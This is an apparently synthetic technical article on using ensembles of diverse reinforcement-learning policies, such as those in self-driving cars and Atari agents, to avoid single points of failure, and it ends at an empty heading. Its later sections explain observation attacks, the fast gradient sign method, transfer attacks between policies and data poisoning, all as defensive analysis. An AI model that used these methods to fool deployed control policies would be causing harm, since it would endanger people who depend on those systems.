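# Ensembles of Diverse Reinforcement Learning Policies as a Defence Against Single Points of Failure

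## What an ensemble of policies is and what it should prevent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions through trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Most reinforcement learning systems run on a single policy and have no backup when it errs. An ensemble puts several policies, called its members, in joint control of one system, and a combiner turns their outputs into one action.

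The idea comes from engineering, where designers duplicate or triplicate equipment to avoid a single point of failure, a component whose failure would by itself make the whole system fail. Spare hardware protects well against wear, because two pumps rarely wear out in the same hour, but it does little against design errors, which identical units share. A policy's mistakes are closer to design errors than to wear, because five copies of one network all make the same mistake on the same input. The members of an ensemble therefore have to differ, particularly in the situations where one of them goes wrong.

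### One policy at the wheel

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a truck stopped in its lane. The state is the full situation, including the position and speed of every vehicle, the grip of the road, and whether the truck's driver is about to open his door. The car never has all of this information. It receives an observation, such as a camera image and a radar reading, and responds with an action, here a steering angle and a pressure on the brake or accelerator. A reward function written by the designers then scores the step, adding a little for each metre of progress and subtracting a lot for a collision.

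*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses π(a|x) for the probability that policy π picks action a given observation x. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash five seconds ahead counts about 60% as much as one now.

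The value function V(s) is that expected sum starting from state s if the car follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum if the car first takes action a and then follows its policy. If Q is 40 for steering left around the truck and 25 for braking, a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest Q-value, steers left.

### How a policy goes wrong

In an observation attack, an attacker slightly alters what the car observes to make it act badly. Formally, the attacker looks for an observation x′ within a distance ε of the true observation x that changes the network's output as much as possible. An attacker who can inspect the network computes the gradient, which measures how the output responds to each pixel, and shifts every pixel a little in the harmful direction. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. According to Schott and colleagues, Behzadan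 and Munir showed in 2017 that deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network, have it too.

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail through ordinary legal moves, without tampering with its sensors. For a self-driving car, this could be another driver who has found a pattern of braking and drifting that the car mishandles. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data or updates from which the policy learns, for example by adding driving records in which cars speed up behind trucks with a certain logo.

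Other failures occur without an attacker. A policy trained in a simulator may meet an overturned truck in snow, which the simulator never produced. The reward may also be faulty. If it favours progress and penalises only collisions, a policy loses nothing by driving within a hand's breadth of a cyclist. Five policies trained on that reward may well all choose this manoeuvre, leaving the combiner no disagreement to act on.

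How well an ensemble resists an attacker depends heavily on what he knows. In a fixed attack, he prepares without considering the defence, perhaps by targeting a single policy that he trained himself for the same task. To beat a majority vote of five policies, the attack must transfer, meaning that a change built against one policy also works on others, and it must fool three members at once. In an adaptive attack, he knows the members and the combiner, and he searches from the start for one change that fools three members together. Resisting fixed attacks is weak evidence that an ensemble will resist adaptive ones. Defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another, was first proposed as a universal defence, but Schott and colleagues report that it still leaves networks vulnerable to effective attacks.

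### Four kinds of combiner

A majority vote suits a car with a short menu of actions such as left, right, brake and straight on. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (2019) writes the rule as

action = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1{a = argmaxₐ′ Qᵢ(s,a′)}

Each member votes for the action it gives the highest Q-value, and the action with the most votes wins, with ties broken arbitrarily. The vote margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up. Some defences against poisoning use a wide margin to prove that a few bad training records cannot change the action.

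In a variant called rank voting, each member gives n − 1 points to its favourite of n actions, n − 2 to the next and so on down to zero. Rank voting and majority voting can choose different actions. Suppose three members rank left first, braking second and straight on third, while two rank braking first, straight on second and left last. Left wins the majority vote by three to two, but braking wins the rank vote by seven points to six.

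Averaging is the natural choice when the action is a number, such as a steering angle, but it is well known that the average of good actions can be bad. Suppose one member would pass a truck by steering 15 degrees left and another by steering 15 degrees right. Either action would work, but their average is zero degrees, which sends the car into the back of the truck. Adding a third member that steers 13 degrees left moves the average only to about 4 degrees left, which may still clip the truck. Averaging works when the good actions lie close together and fails when they form two groups with a bad region between them. *SEERL* (2020), a method for building ensembles efficiently, lists an alternative for continuous actions, which is to divide the range into bins and take a majority vote over the bins.

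One can also average the policies' action probabilities, so that the ensemble chooses left half the time and right half the time and never chooses to drive straight on. But if it draws a new action ten times a second, the car may swing left, then right, and still hit the truck. A vote with a narrow margin can also flip from step to step.

Averaging Q-values can let a member with larger values outweigh the others. Suppose two members each assign 10 to left and 9 to braking, and a third assigns 100 to left and 200 to braking. The averages are 40 for left and about 73 for braking, so the ensemble chooses braking even though the other two members prefer left. Separately trained value functions settle at different levels, so *SEERL* rejects comparing them and uses voting instead. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) prefers voting for the same reason.

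In selection by a score, each member proposes an action, a value estimate or a measure of confidence is used to rate the proposals, and the car carries out the highest-rated one. This avoids averaging a proposal to steer left with one to steer right. The weak spot is now the score, because a badly wrong action will be chosen if its confidence score is very high.

Switching puts one member in charge for a stretch of time. The switch may be random, as in the Q-learning scheme that draws a member at the start of each episode (one full run of the task). It may also be learned, as in *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (2025), where a language model chooses and combines agents according to the current conditions. Random switching makes it harder for an attacker to know which member is in charge, but that member still controls the car alone. If two of five members mishandle the truck, a vote gets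 the car past it every time, while a random switch crashes it 40% of the time. If three of five mishandle it, the vote always fails and the switch fails 60% of the time.

### What stays single

The policies in an ensemble usually share one combiner, and an error in its code can make the whole system fail however many of the policies are sound. A learned switch is itself a policy, with all the weaknesses of one. If the combiner averages outputs, a single member with unbounded output can shift the result by any amount, whereas in a vote a corrupted member still has only one vote.

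A shared sensor is a second possible single point of failure. If all five members use the same camera, mud on the lens blocks the view for all five. Aircraft designers reduce this risk by estimating speed or altitude with instruments that work on different physical principles, so that one disturbance is unlikely to distort every reading.

Weaknesses that come from shared training are harder to see. Members trained in the same simulator all lack experience of whatever it leaves out. When several members fail together because of a shared weakness, it is called a common-cause failure.

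### The arithmetic of five members

Suppose each of five members is wrong in 10% of situations and their errors are independent, so that knowing one member has erred tells nothing about the rest. The majority is wrong when three, four or five members are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.86%, less than a tenth of one member's error. If all five instead fail together in 5% of situations, and each member's total error stays at 10%, then each member errs in 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of the remaining situations. The majority is wrong in about 0.13% of those, so the ensemble is wrong in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013, or about 5.1%, of all situations.

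| Members | Wrong majority, errors independent | Wrong majority, all fail together 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

The individual members are no worse in the right-hand column, so testing them one at a time would never reveal the difference. Adding members doesn't help either, because the failure rate can't fall below 5% however many vote. The calculation is slightly pessimistic in one respect, because it counts any three wrong votes as a lost decision. If the three wrong members choose three different actions, the two correct votes still win.

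Correlated errors also limit the benefit of averaging. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) gives the expected squared error of an average of k members as (1 + ρ(k − 1))σ²/k, where σ² is the squared error of one member and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. Five members reduce the squared error to 20% of σ² if ρ = 0, but only to 60% if ρ = 0.5, and at that correlation no number of members brings it below 50%.

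### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers have long asked whether separately made decision rules fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Its advocates assumed that separate work would lead to unrelated mistakes. The classic test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

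Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for the same simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to a hundred radar points, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the task with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that the screening would not filter out shared errors. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

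Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 inputs with shared failures, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a software researcher's blog post. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher than expected.

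Some of the shared errors came from gaps in understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results when numerical precision is limited. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot 180 degrees. Programs from the two universities had faults in common, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

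Supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students at UCLA, objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA studies had counted identical faults and never tested statistically whether failures coincided, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that a NASA-led study, using programs written by a method close to the critics' own, had reached the same conclusion as theirs. Their argument was the stronger one on the narrow question of independence. The choice of task is open to a fairer objection. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the launch problem combines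 many conditions with OR logic, which hides an internal error unless all the other conditions are false, and so makes visible failures cluster. He thinks the problem may be close to a worst case.

Voting still improved reliability considerably in Knight and Leveson's experiment, even though the programs did not fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that the average three-program system was about ten times more reliable than the average single program. Knight and Leveson report failure rates of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three, which is an improvement by a factor of about seventeen. Based on the published failure counts, an average triple would have failed about once per million inputs if failures had been independent. It actually failed about forty times per million, so the independence formula would have been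 wrong by a factor of forty. Reliability also varied widely, and some triples were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Why should people who never met fail on the same inputs? A model by Eckhardt and Lee, which Littlewood and colleagues explain at length, needs only the assumption that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written in complete isolation both fail on a random input with probability

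E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In a worked example, a single program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.000034, but the true probability is 0.0037, roughly a hundred times higher. Much the same reasoning applies to driving policies. If one policy has just failed, the situation is probably a hard one, so the next policy is more likely to fail in it too.

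One also cannot assume that the variance is negligible and check later. It takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands, and showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the failure rates life-critical software must reach.

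Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) followed up the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents instead of human programmers. They gave the original specification to agents from five systems and ran the 48 programs that passed the screening on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected. Voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups of three never failed.

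One program failed 10,469 times on its own, but no triple failed more than 419 times, so voting eliminated the outlier. The 5,452 triples that failed did so about 416 times each on average, close to the maximum, which means that nearly all of them failed on the same block of inputs. The main cause was a shared geometric error, in which many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

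### Where members can get their differences

The easiest way to get diversity is to vary the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its experience. Members trained from different seeds can behave quite differently, but they share the same simulator, reward and kind of data. Changing the data makes members differ more. Bagging trains each member on its own sample of the data, while boosting targets failures directly by training later members with more weight on the cases that earlier ones got wrong.

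Designers can also train members with different learning algorithms or give them different architectures. A recurrent network uses information from earlier observations, so a change to a single camera frame affects it less than it affects a network that sees only the current frame. If an ensemble contains both, one altered frame may not fool every member. When the task involves other agents, designers can also vary the training opponents. For example, one member could learn among cautious drivers and another among drivers who cut in.

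The software studies suggest that nominal differences between programs may not stop them from failing together. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different programming languages where both had failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined programs by twelve language models on 224 problems. Votes among five programs achieved 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. The share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model, and the choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. These results concern code rather than driving, but policies that differ only in their random seed seem more like programs from the same model than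 programs from different models.

A designer can also reward diversity directly by adding a term to the reward, r + βD, where D measures how much a member's behaviour differs from that of the others and β sets how heavily that difference counts. This is the only one of these methods that pushes members apart on purpose. Members that behave differently may still fail in the same way. The extra term also has a drawback when there is only one good thing to do. With the truck ahead and traffic in both neighbouring lanes, braking is the only safe action, but the term rewards a member for doing something else.

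## Without an attacker: what several policies gain and cost

A policy can turn out badly by chance, without an attacker. Two training runs on the same data that differ only in their random seed can produce one policy that works and one that fails. Hans and Udluft (2010), in *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an ensemble protects against this.

### Balancing a pole

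Their benchmark was a simulated cart with a pole standing upright on it. Every tenth of a second, the policy observed the pole's angle and angular velocity and pushed the cart with −50, 0 or +50 newtons. Random noise changed each push by up to 10 newtons, so a policy that always chose 0 would eventually let the pole fall. The reward was 0 while the pole stayed above the horizontal and −1 when it dropped below, which ended the episode. A policy counted as successful if it could repeatedly balance the pole for 3,000 steps, or five minutes of simulated time.

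The policies learned entirely from recordings of random pushing, with no practice of their own. Random pushing drops the pole after about six steps, so data sets of 25, 50 and 100 episodes held roughly 150, 300 and 600 steps. Hans and Udluft made 50 data sets of each size.

The training method, neural fitted Q-iteration, turns the problem into a series of prediction tasks. The first network learns to predict the immediate reward of each action. Every later network learns to predict

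r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and Q is the previous network's estimate. After enough rounds the estimates take account of rewards many steps ahead, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

Errors can build up because each network learns from the output of the one before. Taking the maximum makes this worse, because random errors often make the highest estimate too high, and the next network learns the inflated value. Training can also swing between good and bad policies. Even with 10,000 episodes of data, Hans and Udluft occasionally saw a round produce a policy that could not balance the pole. A designer who stops after such a round gets a bad policy, and the network's prediction error on held-out data was not enough to identify the bad policies.

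The ensembles used two network shapes, a small one with two hidden layers of five neurons and a deep one with eight hidden layers of ten. The members either voted on the action or averaged their Q-values. The table gives the number of successful policies out of 50.

| Policy | 25 episodes | 50 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small network | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| One deep network | 14 | 22 | 24 |
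| 20 small, vote | 34 | 37 | 48 |
| 20 small, average | 34 | 35 | 50 |
| 20 deep, vote | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| 20 deep, average | 30 | 37 | 42 |
| 10 small and 10 deep, vote | 37 | 43 | 50 |
| 10 small and 10 deep, average | 31 | 39 | 43 |

With 50 episodes of data, a single small network succeeded on 20 of the 50 data sets, while a vote among five such networks succeeded on 38. The vote can succeed even when most of its members would fail alone, because they vote at every step, and a policy that drops the pole after 2,000 steps has probably chosen well at nearly all of them. If the members err in different states, the majority can correct each error before the pole falls.

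Voting and averaging did about equally well when all the networks were small. In mixed ensembles, voting beat averaging in all 12 comparisons. Adding deep networks made averaging worse. With 100 episodes, averaging 20 small networks succeeded on all 50 data sets, while averaging ten small and ten deep networks succeeded on 43. Hans and Udluft suspect that the cause is the mismatch in Q-value scale described earlier. Mixing shapes helped voting, and mixed ensembles beat single-shape ensembles of the same size in 11 of 12 comparisons. Many of these differences are only two or three successes out of 50, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any single difference.

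The gain would have been smaller against a better baseline. Martin Riedmiller, who introduced the training method, had reported 48 successes out of 50 for single networks trained on 100 episodes, so careful tuning also removes much of the bad luck. Voting could not make up for missing data, because all members of an ensemble learned from the same recording and shared its gaps. With 25 episodes, the best ensemble, which had 40 members, still failed on 11 of the 50 data sets.

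### Learning from other members' experience

Most reinforcement learning agents gather their own experience, so the members of an ensemble have to divide that work. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that this has a hidden drawback. They studied Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble of ten deep Q-networks. One randomly chosen member plays each training episode, so each member produces a tenth of the data, but all ten learn from the whole shared store.

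The experiment compared the ensemble with Double DQN, a single agent with the same network design, on 55 Atari games. Both trained on 200 million frames per game. In one test after training, a randomly chosen member of the ensemble played each episode alone, and in another, all ten members voted at each step.

Ensemble members playing alone scored lower than the single agent in most Atari games. Ensembles of another algorithm showed the same loss in three of four simulated robot tasks. Voting raised scores in almost all the Atari games and often made up for the loss. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its members were significantly worse than that agent when playing alone. The benefit in those games came mainly from voting, although earlier work had often credited better exploration. An ensemble that switches control between members would have the weaker members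 but no vote to compensate for them.

Other members' experience is less useful to a policy because it may include few examples of the actions that policy overrates. Suppose one member of a driving ensemble overestimates the value of using the hard shoulder to pass trucks. If it did all the driving, it would try this, hit the barrier and learn that the move is dangerous. But when nine more cautious members do 90% of the driving, the shared store contains few records that could correct the mistake.

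To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical batches of data. The active agent played 90% of the episodes and the passive agent 10%. The passive agent did much worse. The gap was comparable to the one between Double DQN and the ensemble's members, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. This is strong evidence for the proposed cause, because the experiment varies who produced the data while holding the data constant. The ensemble's members outperformed the passive agents, which suggests that exploring more widely helped them, so the results don't show that varied experience is harmful.

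Several obvious fixes had limited success. A larger store of experience helped in two robot tasks but not reliably in Atari. Drawing at least half of a member's training examples from its own play didn't help, and neither did changing the acting member at every step. Using fewer members, or making them share layers, improved the individual members but made their votes more alike, so voting helped less.

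The remedy that worked, Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning, gives each network extra outputs that predict the other members' Q-values. In member i, the output for member j learns

Qᵢʲ(s,a) ← r + γ Q̄ⱼʲ(s′,aⱼ′)

where Q̄ⱼʲ is a periodically updated copy of member j's own value function and aⱼ′ is the action member j would choose next. The extra outputs never choose actions. They push each network to learn features that are useful for all ten policies, while the networks themselves stay separate.

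This added no more than 5% to the number of weights. In a simulated humanoid task, it reduced the members' shortfall against the single agent from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. With voting or averaging, it also gave the best overall results in Atari and the robot tasks. A control with a similar number of extra weights but no extra predictions gained almost nothing, so the benefit doesn't come from network size.

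### Members that drift too far apart

No direct replication seems to have been published. The nearest follow-up is by Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, who trained six policies across 24,576 parallel robot simulations. One policy, the leader, learns from its own experience and from that of five followers. Each follower's record receives the weight

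w = π_leader(a|s) / π_follower(a|s)

so actions that the leader would rarely take count for little. The useful amount of data is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Four records with weights of 1 count as four records, but four with weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as only about 1.2.

Under SAPG, an earlier method, the effective sample size in one robot-hand task was about 2% of the maximum. Penalising followers for moving too far from the leader raised it to 76–94%, depending on the penalty's strength. The full method, which also rewards followers for differing from one another, raised the final score on a two-armed task from 5 to 35, but made no significant difference on two of the six hand tasks. Shitanda and colleagues' results support the view that ensemble members learn poorly from others that are very different from them. But their followers only gather data for the leader,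 so the experiment doesn't measure whether a vote among such similar policies would still be reliable.

In this field, "ensemble" often means something narrower than a group of complete policies. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, lists many methods that duplicate only the critic (the network that estimates values), in one case 50 times. These methods may train a better policy, but if only one policy acts, it remains a single point of failure.

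### Splitting one training budget

Hans and Udluft trained every network in the ensemble in full, so an ensemble of 20 used about 20 times as much training computation as the network it was compared with. A stricter test gives the ensemble and its comparison network the same total training computation.

In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) ran such a test on language models that learn to solve mathematics problems by trial and error. They froze each model and trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change its behaviour. They either gave all 2,000 training problems and 16,000 practice attempts to one adapter or divided them equally among 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each arrangement then answered every test problem 160 times, and they took its most common answer as final.

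Dividing the budget made the vote more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Long training made a single adapter's answers more accurate but more alike. In the Llama model, for example, the average accuracy of one answer rose from 30.0% to 38.9% during training, while the correlation between errors rose from 0.28 to 0.46. The vote's accuracy reached 58.5% partway through and then fell to 51.5%.

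Much of this advantage disappears if the single adapter stops training early. The ensemble won ten of 16 comparisons and tied one against an adapter stopped after as many steps as one ensemble member. Ensembles of two or four adapters won four of these comparisons and lost four. The case for splitting is stronger with eight or more adapters, where the ensemble won six of eight comparisons and tied one. The ensemble also beat a vote among the untrained model's answers in only nine of 16 cases.

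Each adapter learned only from its own attempts, which avoids the problem that Lin and colleagues found. But each member also gets less practice, and when data are scarce this loss can outweigh the benefit. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) compared ensembles of three and five policies that learned by copying recorded demonstrations. More members generally helped, except when they divided the demonstrations between them. Giving all five members every demonstration, in different orders, worked best.

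Ensemble members can become different even when they start from the same network. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) started several language-model policies from one network and held the total number of practice attempts constant, with two policies making eight attempts each instead of one making 16. Separate data and updates quickly made their answers more diverse.

### What ten members cost

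If one policy needs an amount E of experience to train, N separately trained policies need NE, and running them takes N times the computation and memory. Pooling the experience brings the training requirement back to E, but each policy then learns mostly from experience the others collected.

Members can also share a trunk, the early layers that extract features from an observation. Each member then has its own head, the later layers that turn those features into an action or a set of Q-values. If the trunk takes t multiplications per decision and a head takes h, the ensemble needs

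separate networks: N(t + h)
shared trunk: t + Nh

The same formulas give the number of weights if t and h stand for the weights in each part.

The Atari network that Lin and colleagues used is a convenient example. Its three convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, form the trunk. They take 7.74 million multiplications but contain only 78,000 weights, because each filter is reused across the whole image. For a game with 18 possible actions, the head takes 1.61 million multiplications and has the same number of weights. Leaving out small correction terms called biases, ten members compare as follows:

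| Arrangement | Frames of play | Multiplications per decision | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 200 million | 9.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Ten networks, each with its own play | 2 billion | 93.5 million | 16.9 million |
| Ten networks, pooled play | 200 million | 93.5 million | 16.9 million |
| Ten heads on one trunk, pooled play | 200 million | 23.9 million | 16.2 million |

Sharing the trunk saves 74% of the computation but only 4% of the memory. Sixteen adapters on a language model, by contrast, take far less memory than sixteen complete models, but each answer still needs its own pass through the whole network because the adapters change calculations in every layer.

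Elapsed time rises by a smaller factor than the number of multiplications. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, training on one server took about two days for the single agent, three and a half for ten separate networks with pooled play, and three for ten heads on a shared trunk. A graphics processor can update ten small networks at once, and the amount of play stayed the same. Ten agents that each gathered their own experience would take about 20 days on that server if trained one after another, or two days on ten servers. For a car that learns on real roads, the extra experience would probably cost much more than the extra computation.

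### Delay, ties and testing

If the members run in parallel, a decision takes as long as the slowest member plus the combiner, but if they run one after another, their times add up. A car that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each. At 15 milliseconds per network, five members in succession fit within the limit and ten do not. Even in parallel, if ten members are each late for 1% of decisions, independently of the others, all ten are on time for only about 90%. The combiner could go ahead with the votes it has, but then the designers must also test how the car drives with missing votes.

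An odd number of members rules out ties only when there are two actions. With four actions, five members can split their votes two, two and one. Lin and colleagues broke ties at random, which is fine for Atari. But a car that does this may act differently in the same situation, which makes its failures harder to reproduce. A fixed fallback such as braking is easier to test, but it gives an attacker a new target, because creating a tie may be easier than winning the vote. A close vote can also be a useful warning that the situation is unfamiliar.

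Two good plans can combine badly, as they did with the stopped truck. For such cases, Hans and Udluft propose giving control to the ensemble member that most often agrees with the majority. They didn't test the idea, and it would leave a single policy in control.

A combiner can also discard the best action. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gave a robot policy several wordings of each instruction and carried out the most central of the resulting actions. A weaker policy's success rate fell from 85.6% to 68.8% on one set of tasks. The action for the wording used in training tended to lie away from the centre, so the combiner often discarded it. A stronger policy's success rate changed little on the same tasks. One policy produced all the actions here, but an ensemble with one good member and several poor ones could lose performance in the same way.

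Members that consult one another before voting may lose their diversity. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) found that exchanging complete solutions erased the diversity of teams of language-model agents within one round. It is safer to collect the votes before any member sees the others' choices.

Maintenance grows with the number of members as well. If a new camera changes the images, every member may need retraining. Replacing one member can change the outcome wherever the vote is close, so the designers have to test the whole ensemble again. They also have to test members individually, because a majority can hide a broken member until another one fails. Supporting a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 4,600 failure-free trials by the earlier estimate, so testing five members and the complete ensemble takes about 27,600. The designers can't test each member just by replaying the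 ensemble's drives, because a member that steers differently will meet different situations.

### What shared trunks and distillation give up

A shared trunk is a single point of failure. If a small change to the camera image makes the trunk represent a stopped truck as open road, every head receives the same false features, though the heads may still choose different actions. Sharing the trunk saves computation by using a single copy of the layers that an observation attack affects first.

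In the Atari experiments, sharing the three convolutional layers did not improve the voted score over separate networks. Lin and colleagues didn't attack either version, so the size of the loss in security is unknown. Adapters have a similar weakness, since a fault in the frozen model can affect all of them. When Williams and colleagues trained seven adapters on separate random sets of problems, the correlation between their errors ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the four models. Some of that correlation comes from problems that are hard for every adapter.

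Distillation saves computation in a different way, by training a new network, the student, to imitate an existing policy, the teacher. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, write a simple version of the training loss as

(1/n) Σₛ (π_student(s) − π_teacher(s))²

where the sum runs over n recorded states. If the teacher is an ensemble of ten networks, the student can learn its combined decisions and then run alone. In the Atari example this would cut the work per decision from 93.5 million multiplications to 9.4 million. The student may keep much of the protection against an unlucky training run, because the ensemble has already outvoted the bad member. But the student has no other members to outvote its own mistakes, and no disagreement to serve as a warning. An attacker again needs to fool only one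 network.

Weltevrede and colleagues use distillation in the opposite direction. They train one agent, distil it into several students with different random starting weights, and average the students' outputs. The students learn from recorded states, so training them takes only a fraction of the experience needed to train the agent.

One example from Weltevrede and colleagues is a robot arm that reaches for a target. During training, the arm's shoulder sits at one of four positions around the target, 90 degrees apart, but in the test it can be at any angle. The correct movement relative to the target is always the same. Student policies may make different errors at unfamiliar angles, and averaging cancels some of those errors. Under strict assumptions, they prove a performance bound that improves with more students and more varied training states. In experiments that didn't meet the assumptions,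 an ensemble distilled on diverse data still did significantly better than the original agent in new settings.

Averaging works here because the students differ from their teacher in partly random ways. It can't correct errors that they all copied from the teacher, whether those errors came from poisoned data, a faulty reward or an unlucky training run.

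## Atari: attacks that carry over from one policy to another

An attacker who has a copy of only one member of an ensemble can beat a majority vote only if the attack transfers to enough of the others. Some of the first measurements of transfer came from Atari games and used an attack called the fast gradient sign method.

### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose first that a network's preference for a bad action is a weighted sum of the pixels, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and that an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To increase the sum as much as possible, the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, which adds ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Each pixel contributes little, but a typical Atari policy reads the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, so n = 28,224. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the sum rises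 by 0.28. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only 0.0017.

A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but over small distances it often behaves like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. The attacker runs the current image x through the network and notes the action it rates highest, a*. A well-trained policy usually chooses well, so he treats a* as the right action and tries to make it less likely. He defines a loss

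J(x) = −log π(a*|x)

which grows as the probability of a* falls. He then computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and adds the result to the image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x))

A tiny change to one pixel usually doesn't change which action a deep Q-network chooses, so the gradient of that choice is zero. The attacker therefore converts the Q-values into probabilities, where action a has probability e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(b), and computes the gradient from those. The policy itself still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

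An attacker can also limit the total change to the input instead of the change per pixel, and concentrate that change on the most influential pixels. With ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white. In the table-tennis game Pong, an attack of this kind drew a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

### Four games and three training algorithms

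In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried the method on policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained some policies with deep Q-learning (DQN) and some with TRPO, which adjusts the policy directly but limits how far each update can move it. They trained others with A3C, in which parallel copies of the agent train a policy and a value function together. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best.

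When the attacker had full access to the target's network, an ε of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Pixel brightness ran from 0 to 1, so this ε is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image. The change is invisible, but saving the frame as an 8-bit image would also erase it. An attacker using so small an ε therefore has to alter the numbers just before they enter the network, and one who tampers with the screen or the camera needs a larger ε. Policies from all three algorithms were vulnerable, especially the DQN policies, and particularly in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

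Huang and colleagues then tested attacks made without a copy of the target policy. In one setting, the attacker knew the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, but not the random starting weights. He trained his own policy in the same way and used it to compute the changes. In the other setting, he didn't know the algorithm either, so he trained his substitute with a different one.

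Attacks did the most harm when the attacker had full access to the target policy, less when he used a substitute trained with the same algorithm, and least when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. Attacks that crossed between algorithms still lowered scores significantly in most games, especially at larger values of ε. When the attacker concentrated the change on a few pixels, these attacks were almost as effective as those within the same algorithm in most combinations. A few changed pixels can look like a ball, for example, and may well fool any policy that has learned to follow the ball.

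Attacks transfer better between policies that differ only in their random seed than between policies trained with different algorithms, so mixing algorithms should make a voting ensemble somewhat more robust, though not much against the few-pixel attack. Huang and colleagues used the same network architecture for all their policies, so their experiment doesn't show how much mixing architectures would add.

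Members that learn from a shared store of experience have another weakness. In Behzadan and Munir's *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), a second Q-network learned from the first one's stored experience, and images altered to fool the first network also affected the second. Bootstrapped DQN pools its members' experience in a similar way.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

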